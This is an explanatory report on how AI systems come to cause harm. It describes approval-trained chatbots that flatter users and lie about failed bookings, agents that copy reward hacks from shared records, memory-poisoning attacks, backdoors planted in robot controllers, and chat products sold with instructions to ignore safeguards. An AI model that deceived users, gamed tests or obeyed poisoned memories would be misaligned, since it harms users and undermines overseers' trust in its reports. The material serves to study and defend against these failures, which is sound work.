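Those agents mostly rewrote text, but a company can also adjust a model's weights to win more approval from its users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, some months before OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

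In one experiment, researchers trained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B, over repeated rounds of conversation. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted support for it. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had gone through. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

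In these runs every simulated user could be won over by harmful means, which is unrealistic. The team therefore made only 2% of users in the therapy setting vulnerable, and gave them background details that suggested they were gullible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the details didn't suggest that the vulnerable users were gullible.

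A simplified case shows why training leads to this behaviour. Suppose vulnerable users account for 2% of conversations and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of honest advice. A model that is always honest gets approval in 98% of conversations, one that always encourages gets it in 2%, and one that tells the users apart and responds accordingly gets it in all of them. Feedback from the majority can't correct the third model, because it gives them honest advice. The model behaves as if it had a backdoor triggered by vulnerable users, though nobody planted one.

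Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the change. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

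Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, later repeated three of the four settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion weights, making half of the users vulnerable. Some, but not all, of the models again learned to exploit those users. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). When the chatbot was a general adviser or discussed politics, larger models exploited users more (+0.81 and +0.72).

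In further tests, part of this reversal came from the therapist's role, which seems to make larger models more cautious. Part came from larger models being better at noticing from a user's writing style that the user wants validation. Two models without safety training behaved about as badly in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, so the protection came from safety training and not from size alone. The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues selected the best- and worst-rated conversations from a large batch, which can reinforce a rare harmful reply. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model had to produce harmful replies fairly often before training could strengthen them.

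Approval from an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion weights on the preferences of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misconduct rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, though often from a low level. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where false information rose 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts became more accurate. Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so at least the persuasive skill carried over to humans.

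*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces flattery in ordinarily built chatbots mainly to pre-training and to fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on people's preferences. This is compatible with the finding that heavy training on approval can make a model much worse.

Users can also give dishonest ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from people with no special access was enough to make a model spread false information to everyone who used it.

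### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so one agent's experience can change how another behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this effect with about 20,000 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent.

The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returned the test's wrong answer, and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, in which an automatic check had marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Among agents that saw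 an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they learned only from the text in their context, and the change lasted only as long as that text remained there. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, hardly above the 32%. A developer could therefore undo most of this learning by clearing the record, but a test of a single agent would miss the problem.

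Being told that work would be accepted, or had been, made agents much more likely to cheat. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, but only 68% did so when the record added that auditors had later overturned the decision. Even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. The record showed agents how to cheat as well as whether cheating was accepted, and no honest method could pass the test.

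Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On the next problem, with the example gone, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

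About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open-weight models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat. Differences in training may explain this contrast, though Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one. All the tasks were of the same kind, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

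### Planting false memories

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to store false or harmful notes that affect its later work. The attacker only needs a way to get the agent to read certain text, such as a web page or a shared document, and doesn't need access to the weights or to the memory itself.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, separate three steps. The assistant has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. The overall success rate is the product

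P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

so a defence that makes any one step unlikely protects the user. Assistants differed most at the first step. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories and Kimi K2.6 up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that aimed to make it take some action, so the attack could succeed at most 7.5% of the time on those. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. In a design where a separate program manages the memory, the whole attack changed what the assistant told users in 41% to 74% of tests.

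Defences blocked some of these attacks but didn't work reliably on every model or against an attacker who adapted to them. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *MemPoison*. They tested ten models on 1,227 cases and found that, without any defence, false memories produced the attacker's intended answer 55% to 67% of the time. Checking each note before storing it worked fairly well when the note was obviously harmful, but much less well when the harm came from a combination of innocent-looking notes or from a note that mattered only in some later situation. In the warehouse, a filter might reject a note that tells the robot to ignore people, but it would probably accept one note saying that aisle 7 is closed to staff and another saying that robots may drive at full speed in closed aisles.

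*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against malicious instructions in web pages and documents also leave gaps here. *SMSR* (2026) reports that attacks are less successful when a store is already full of legitimate notes, because the false notes have to compete with them for retrieval. In pre-training, by contrast, extra clean text made little difference to poisoning. The protection from legitimate notes is limited. In one earlier attack that the paper describes, 10 poisoned entries in a store of 110 supplied 48% of what the agent retrieved.

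### Short runs and simulated users

The longest of these runs lasted just over 800 steps, which an assistant used by a whole office could pass in a few weeks. The runs are too short to show whether the early decline would hold steady over years of use, fade, or be replaced by a new fault.

The users were nearly all simulated too. Training a chatbot on the approval of real people in distress would be unethical if the researchers expected it to harm them, so Williams and colleagues had good reason to avoid it. But a language model playing a vulnerable person may be easier to please than a real one, and it doesn't return a month later to report problems. Other language models also judged most of the results. Few of the agents had a supervisor, such as a warehouse foreman, who would notice unsafe behaviour and correct it, so the experiments probably understate how much honest feedback could help.

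The biggest gap is that none of these experiments followed a product whose weights changed from day to day while real customers used it. The models that Shao and colleagues tested had trained on tasks they made up themselves, and the approval experiments used simulated ratings. A direct test would give some customers a model that keeps learning and others a frozen copy, and send both models the same harmful requests every week. Cursor already updates a model's weights from live use several times a day, so a company in its position could run that test.

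## Robots with fixed programs and robots with learned control

Most of the experiments described so far used language models, which do harm through what they write or the software they operate, whereas a robot can crush someone. Industrial robots have killed workers since the 1970s, and most of those robots seem to have been unable to learn.

### Deaths at work in the United States

The first known death caused by a robot in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979, when a robot arm that fetched parts hit a worker. The arm went on working, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. Layne (2023), a researcher at the US government's institute for workplace safety (NIOSH), recounts this case in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Layne searched the written descriptions in a national register of deaths at work and found 41 later deaths that involved robots.

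Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 cases. In at least 32 cases the robot touched the victim while moving under its own power, and in at least 24 somebody was maintaining it at the time. Where the record described the maintenance, it was usually a small job, such as clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

In a typical fatal accident in 1984, a die-casting operator walked into a robot's work area without shutting off the power, and the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, he had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a week of robot training three weeks earlier. In a more recent case, a worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted.

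The robots in these descriptions made their usual movements while someone was in the way, and nothing suggests that they departed from their programs. Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, over 95% of them in manufacturing.

### Fences, speed limits and certification

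A robot arm that welds car doors repeats the same path all day. An engineer can work out how far it reaches, put a fence beyond that, and fit the gate with a switch that stops the arm. Such a machine also suits certification, because an inspector who watches a few cycles has seen nearly everything it will do. These safeguards are weakest during maintenance, when people have to go inside the fence. Layne concludes that the best protection from traditional robots is to respect the guarded area and, for any non-routine job, to shut the power off completely and lock it off.

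A mobile robot has no fence, so engineers rely on its speed and brakes. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at a rate a, it stops within

d = vt + v² / 2a

The fixed-program warehouse robot cuts power to its wheels when the scanner detects something 1.5 metres away. Suppose it reacts in 0.1 seconds and then slows by 3 metres per second every second. At 2 metres per second, it stops in about 0.9 metres, before reaching a person standing in the aisle. At 3 metres per second, it needs 1.8 metres and hits them. The 1.5-metre rule is safe only if the robot never goes faster than about 2.7 metres per second. In a fixed program, an engineer can find the line that sets the top speed.

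### From camera images to movement

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and produces movements. *BadVLA* (2025) gives the usual form of the output for a robot arm, a list of seven numbers:

a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δα, Δβ, Δγ, g)

The first three numbers set how far the gripper moves in each direction, the next three set how far it turns, and g sets whether it opens or closes. One widely used model, OpenVLA, divides the range of each number into 256 intervals and picks one the way a language model picks its next word. Other models predict a whole stretch of movement at once. The Robot Report describes models from the American company Physical Intelligence that take about a tenth of a second to predict the next 50 steps. Separate software turns the predictions into commands for the joints and keeps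 them within limits on force and speed. The cameras then supply new images, and the model predicts again.

The weights come mostly from recordings of people steering robots by remote control. This makes the robots flexible but unreliable. If a task took 50 steps and the model got each one right 99% of the time, it would finish only about 61% of its attempts (0.99⁵⁰). Real robots can do worse, because their mistakes aren't independent. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that a small slip leaves the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where a bigger slip is more likely.

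Engineers cannot plot the path of a robot with learned control beforehand. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings, according to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*. An inspector can test the robot with some shirts on some tables, but those tests predict its behaviour at the next table less reliably than a few cycles of a welding arm predict its next weld.

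A fence would still work for a robot arm with learned control, because the arm's reach depends on the length of its parts, not on the weights of its neural network. But customers want many of these robots for jobs among people in homes, shops and warehouses, where nobody will put up a fence.

### Backdoors in robot controllers

A vision-language-action model can have a backdoor, just as a language model can, and the trigger can be an ordinary object in front of the camera. *BadVLA* was an early demonstration, done only in simulation. The altered OpenVLA models completed 93% to 100% of their tasks without the trigger, about as many as the original models, but at most 5% when a coloured patch, a red mug or a red stick was in view.

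Those robots only failed, and failure is much easier to cause than a chosen action. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, planted sequences of movements in three models. The robots carried out the planted sequence in 58% of triggered trials in simulation and 50% on a real Franka arm. Another backdoor, meant to make the gripper let go, worked in over 90% of simulated trials but only 20% of real ones with the same model, so success rates in simulation can be a poor guide to real robots.

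In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) got better results while poisoning only 1% of the recordings. They then trained a real AgileX arm to do four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl, using 200 normal recordings and two poisoned ones for each task. The poisoned recordings were meant to make the arm ignore its instruction and put an extra blue cup on a white plate whenever that cup was on the table. The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials, and it failed the task it had been given in 72.

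| Study | Robot | Planted behaviour | Success with the trigger | Normal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Simulated arms (OpenVLA) | Fail the task | 95% or more | 93–100%, originally 95–98% |
| Li and colleagues | Real Franka arm | Carry out a chosen task | 50% | 60%, no figure for a clean model |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated arms, four models | Carry out a chosen task | 78% | About 4 points lower |
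| Huang and colleagues | Real AgileX arm | Carry out a chosen task | 57.5% | 60%, clean model 62.5% |

Because the losses in the last column are small, a customer who tried out a poisoned robot would probably not notice anything wrong. The planted tasks were harmless and did not include hitting a person.

Huang and colleagues used only two poisoned recordings per task, but they also controlled how the model was trained, so their result doesn't show that a stranger could do the same by adding recordings to a public collection. With the same share of poisoned recordings, older attacks that relied more on the recordings alone got the robot to complete the planted task in at most 15.5% of simulated trials on average, though they still made it fail its real task about 80% of the time. In the comparisons that *BadVLA* reports, recordings that paired the trigger with random movements ruined the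 model, leaving the robot unable to do anything. *ATAAT* (2026) found that BadVLA's own success fell to 13.1% when the attacker could only supply data. On this evidence, a stranger who can only add recordings might make a robot fail when the trigger appears, but would struggle to make it do something specific. A contractor who trains the robot for its owner could do much more.

Further training on clean recordings weakened the backdoor only a little. After 5,000 steps, the planted task succeeded in 73% of simulated trials, down from 86%, and the normal success rate fell by five percentage points.

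Detection looks more promising. *TMT* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what a model's internal activity looks like in normal use and raises an alarm when it changes. On simulated tasks outside its training data, the monitor caught between 74% and 100% of triggered runs, depending on the attack, with false alarms in 0% to 9% of normal runs. On a real WidowX arm it caught every triggered run with no false alarms, though in only two tasks. But for the attack that opens the gripper, the alarm came on average more than five rounds of prediction after the trigger appeared, and by then a robot holding a knife could have dropped it.

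The same team retrained poisoned models to act as if the trigger weren't there. Their success rate with the trigger present rose from almost nothing to between 92% and 96%. But the retraining used pairs of scenes with and without the trigger, so the owner would first have to know what the trigger was.

### Where robots in commercial use learn

In 2026 most learned robots are still in pilots and trials. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of their household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, by the company's own count. Some other learned robots already do paid work, and their makers use that work as training data.

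Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two such customers. Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco, and Ultra's pack online orders in American warehouses. People monitor the robots remotely and take over when one gets stuck. The recordings go back to Physical Intelligence, which uses them to train its next model. Including Weave's recordings halved the number of times a person had to step in during a load of laundry. Physical Intelligence has also trained a model by reinforcement learning on robots' own attempts and people's corrections. This more than doubled the model's output on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

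In these cases the maker does the training between versions, which largely prevents drift. But if the training introduced a harmful behaviour and the maker's tests missed it, every robot that got the update would have it. Physical Intelligence has published the weights of its earlier π0 model, so anyone can retrain that model without the company's help.

Reimagine Robotics, founded by former Google DeepMind staff, sells something closer to the robot that learns at work. Its machines tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics business and take apart used hard drives. Workers show a robot a task, watch it try, and correct it on the spot. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), based on a company release, doesn't say whether these corrections change the weights, where that happens, or whether anybody checks them first. Those details determine how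 much damage a careless or spiteful teacher could do.

### The case for the learned robot

An intruder's change to a fixed program can be more reliable than a backdoor in a learned controller. If someone rewrites a welding arm's path, the arm will follow the new path every time, whereas the best backdoor on a real arm worked in just over half of trials.

False sensor signals can mislead a robot of either kind. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 500 papers on attacks and defences and finds that each added ability gives attackers another means of attack. A simple sensor can only receive false signals, while a robot with a lasting memory can also store false information. This supports the view that learning adds danger, but the review covers what researchers have tried and does not measure how often people get hurt.

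Learned control could also prevent some of the accidents in Layne's records. The arm in the 1979 case could not detect people. An arm controlled by a model that recognises people in camera images could stop or move around them. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to the US safety regulator, calls for collision avoidance that can detect individual limbs, and for measures to prevent finger amputations after contact. Writing rules for every way a hand can look to a camera would be very hard, so a system that detects limbs would probably have to be trained. It needn't control the arm, because a factory could keep the fixed program and add a trained system that can only stop it. A mistake by that system would either interrupt work for a few minutes or leave the workers as exposed as before.

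The best protection doesn't depend on what the controller has learned. In the stopping-distance formula, v, t and a depend on the motors, the scanner and the brakes. If a device outside the model limits the warehouse robot to 2 metres per second, the robot stops within 0.9 metres whether careful drivers or a saboteur trained it. The device should be separate from the computer that runs the model. Otherwise, an intruder could remove the limit and retrain the robot in one visit.

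Limits on force work in a similar way, but their effectiveness depends on what the robot is holding, because pressure is force divided by area. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, is harmless from a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but the same push from a knife point of one square millimetre exerts 1,000 times the pressure. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a KUKA arm with sharp tools and drove them into soft tissue, with and without a system that senses force and stops the arm. The tools went in deep when the arm did not have this system.

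These limits would not have stopped the planted tasks in the backdoor experiments, which used ordinary movements at ordinary speeds. A robot can put the wrong bottle in a medicine cabinet without breaking any rule about force. Independent limits therefore protect people well from being hit or crushed, but very little from harmful tasks that a robot can do without exceeding those limits.

### Why accident records can't settle the comparison

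Layne's count ends in 2017, before robots with vision-language-action models entered paid work. The count is also uncertain because the register had no code for robots. Layne searched for words such as "robot" and "driverless" instead, and expects to have missed some cases. An earlier NIOSH count found 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne's count over a shorter period (Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*). NIOSH has since said that a standard way of classifying robot injuries would help (CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*). *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) adds more data, but it also relied on a keyword search and ends before the new robots arrived.

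A fair comparison also requires data on how much time people spend near each kind of robot. Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, while robot-related deaths in the United States stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years. The risk per robot may have fallen a great deal, but these figures don't show how many of the robots were in the United States or how many hours people worked beside them. The robots also do different jobs. A light arm that folds towels would probably kill fewer people than a heavy one that lifts car doors, regardless of which one had learned its movements.

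Deaths are also too rare to show how safe a small fleet is. If a type of robot kills an average of p people per robot-year, the chance of seeing no deaths in N robot-years is about e^(−pN), which drops below 5% only when N is larger than 3/p. If fixed-program robots killed one person in every 100,000 robot-years, robots with learned control would need about 300,000 robot-years without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that they were less deadly. In February 2026 Ultra was working towards hundreds of deployments, and even 1,000 robots would take 300 years to reach that total.

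Injuries are more frequent, so studying them could produce an answer much sooner. Injury reports would have to record whether the robot's control was programmed or learned, which version it was running and when it last changed. Employers would also have to log the hours people spent within the robot's reach.

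## The record of deployed systems

Robots with learned control are too new to have much of an accident record. Chatbots and image models have been in public use for longer, and several have failed publicly. People still cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as proof that a machine will learn abusive behaviour from its users.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft said it would get smarter the more people talked to it, as Fortune (2016) reported. Within hours Tay was praising Hitler. Microsoft shut it down about 16 hours after launch, when it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

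Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. In an emailed statement quoted by Snopes (2016), the company linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning. In another, reported in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March it apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but didn't explain how the attack worked.

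A blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), reconstructed the day's events from tweets and posts on the message board 4chan. Users there started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and spent almost six hours provoking the chatbot, which produced plenty of jokes but none of the worst tweets. At 16:50 somebody discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later another user posted instructions. People then shared pictures of the replies. Some of the pictures left out the request, so the repeated text looked like Tay's own opinion.

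The blogger first wrote that Tay had stored and reused these phrases, then searched for examples, found none and withdrew the claim the same day. Repeating a phrase on request requires no learning. The command was probably a written rule left over from development. If so, a fixed program with the same rule would have been just as easy to abuse.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets had no such prompt. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity traced many of the most-shared replies to Tay's original training data. One apparently witty answer copied a tweet from a month earlier. Smerity concluded that Tay was toxic before it was released to the public, and that it may not have learned from its conversations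 at all.

PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American research organisation MITRE, gives the opposite account, in which users skewed Tay's data through the repeat command and Tay then used the same language unprompted with innocent people. An unprompted insult doesn't show which account is right, because it could also have come from the old data. Somebody would need Microsoft's logs to show that Tay used a phrase on its own only after users had taught it.

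Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case of a machine said to have learned abuse, but the evidence that it did is weak. Many of its worst tweets repeated users' words on command, some others came from old training data, and nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many of the rest came from learning.

A less famous chatbot is a clearer example. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He read the logs and found that one particularly vitriolic user had taught it. He left it running to see whether it would recover, and after some months of conversation with other people it was much better, with occasional relapses. This is one man's story on a programmers' forum, but unlike the Tay case, it includes a record of who taught the bot.

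### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

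This model learned its new behaviour partly from ordinary users. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score answers for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

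A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight u and the main signal has weight 1 − u, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 − 0.2u

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3u

The two are equal at u = 0.4. Training favours honesty below that value and flattery above it. Suppose u starts at 0.30 and two separate changes would each raise it by 0.06. Either change alone brings u to 0.36 and leaves the model honest, but both together bring it to 0.42, and the model learns to flatter.

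The numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same pattern. The update combined new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but each may have contributed to the problem.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on standard test sets, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured flattery. OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause it, and a model that had learned to win approval would score well on them.

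Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when the measured results look good.

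Users' approval is a plausible cause of the flattery, which fits the experiments in which models trained on simulated approval learned to exploit vulnerable users. But the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish versions of the model trained with one change left out at a time, which would have shown how much the ratings contributed. It also said stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

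OpenAI chose what to reward, trained a new version and released it. The weights stayed the same between updates, so the model did not drift during use. Users rated single replies, and probably few of them thought of it as training. There is no sign that they meant harm.

### Grok, where the instructions changed

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This looked similar to the Tay incident, but xAI gave a different kind of explanation.

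Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update restored some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Engineers tested the instructions and blamed one that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and others that told it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. As a result, Grok went along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. xAI deleted the old code and published the new instructions.

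On this account, Grok's behaviour changed because xAI put bad instructions in its context and users added extremist posts for it to imitate, not because anyone had retrained it. The influence of the posts is a form of learning within a session, and it ends with the thread. Engineers could also read the faulty instructions, much as they can read a fixed program, whereas GPT-4o's flattery wasn't written in lines that OpenAI could find and delete.

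xAI's experiments are better evidence than a guess, but the company didn't publish the results and had an obvious interest in a simple cause. Its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), had talked about training and about updating the model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and considers it likely that the training played a part as well. That seems right. The same sentence can have very different effects on two models with different weights, so an instruction is rarely the whole cause. But the timing strongly suggests that the instructions set it off.

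### Image models retrained to produce abuse

Tay, GPT-4o and Grok embarrassed the companies that ran them. In the clearest case of deliberate retraining for harm, people have used open-weight image models to produce child sexual abuse imagery.

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe the release of open image models in 2021–2022 as a step change, because people without technical expertise could then misuse them. Offenders also fine-tune these models, mostly through low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that modifies the model's output. The training takes little time and runs on an ordinary home computer.

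The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity with legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material in order to get it removed. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 separate AI models on offer on one dark-web forum, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others those of child actors or young athletes. Offenders routinely retrain these models on existing photographs of abuse, which itself harms the victims again.

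Here, the retrained files prove that the systems learned and who taught them. The files are small and work offline, so nobody can recall them once they have spread.

It is less clear how fast the problem is growing. The charity's figures are usually quoted as steep rises, and for video they are. For still images the trend is more complicated:

| Period | AI videos | AI still images |
|---|---|---|
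| 2024 | 13 | About 7,000 |
| 2025 | 3,443 | 4,512 |
| January to June 2026 | No figure in the October release | 6,310 |

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the newest count, with 40% more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, or 2.8 times the monthly rate. The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 images and videos in 2025, which its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) put at 14% more than the year before. The 2024 figure for images is inferred from that increase, which implies a total of about 7,040, nearly all of it still images.

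If the charity counted the same way each year, videos increased sharply in 2025, while still images fell by about a third before rising again. The two published figures for images in 2025 differ slightly (subtracting the videos from the total leaves 4,586), so the counting rules may not be identical. The totals also depend on what analysts find and have time to assess.

None of these totals shows how many images came from a retrained model. Some came from ordinary models with poor safeguards, or from apps that alter a photograph of a clothed person. InternetUA, citing *The Guardian*, reports that 420 children had asked a British removal service for help with images they believed somebody had faked or altered to look sexual, already more than the 397 in all of 2025. Most of the people who made those images probably didn't train anything. Britain nonetheless treats retraining as a separate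 problem, and bans adapting a model to make such images or passing on a model adapted to make them.

### Chat models sold to criminals

Sellers on criminal forums advertise chatbots that will write scam messages and malicious code. Some of these products are retrained models, and others are well-known models under a new name.

WormGPT, which went on sale in 2023, was reportedly an open model called GPT-J with further training on material about malware. Its maker soon closed it, but later products used its name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of them and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Both relied on instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

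To stop a seller who passes customers' requests to its hosted model, a company can close the seller's account or train the model to resist those instructions. There is no account to close if the seller uses a retrained open-weight model instead.

Retrained chat models are common. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched for them on Hugging Face, the main public collection of open models. The researchers mapped which models descended from which others and what data they were trained on. They labelled a few models and datasets as censored or uncensored, then used a learning program to label the rest. They found more than 11,000 models that were probably uncensored, and evidence that hundreds of malicious applications used some of them.

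Developers can make a model that doesn't refuse requests without having to remove any safety training. In one case, they started with Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model, which had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on three datasets of conversations from which the refusals had been deliberately deleted. The model learned to converse without learning to refuse.

The labels are inferred from a model's ancestry, and an uncensored model isn't necessarily used for crime, since novelists and security researchers use them too. Nobody has a reliable count of the crimes in which a retrained chat model made a difference. Because anyone can easily remove refusals, the number of such models is better evidence of how little effort they take to make than of how much harm they do.

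### Poisoned data outside the laboratory

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money. PromptRiskDB reports that someone had submitted many samples to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples were all made at the same moment and had 74% to 98% of their code in common. An automatic tool had produced them by mutating one original. Some didn't run but were still classified as members of the family.

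Security companies can use such collections to train their detectors, so mislabelled junk could teach a detector to make mistakes. The poisoned samples entered the collection with the intended label. The account doesn't identify the culprit or show that any detector got worse as a result.

A pro-Russian propaganda network of about 150 websites, known as Pravda, publishes enormous numbers of articles that few people read. Many observers believe the articles are meant to be picked up by the software that collects text for AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

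Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly in reply to questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. Both teams' figures can be correct because they chose different questions, and NewsGuard's were all about claims known to come from the network.

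Neither result shows that anyone had poisoned a model's weights. In NewsGuard's test, seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, which suggests they found the articles through a web search while answering. If so, the false claim was in the context and not necessarily in the weights, and the company could remove it by blocking the sites. To tell whether the claim came from the weights or the search, a tester would have to switch the search off and ask again.

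Poisoning with propaganda is also likely to be harder than planting a backdoor. Clean pages don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they can't contradict the backdoor, but thousands of them contradict a false claim about a well-reported war. Propaganda therefore works best on obscure subjects, which is where Alyukov and colleagues found most of the references.

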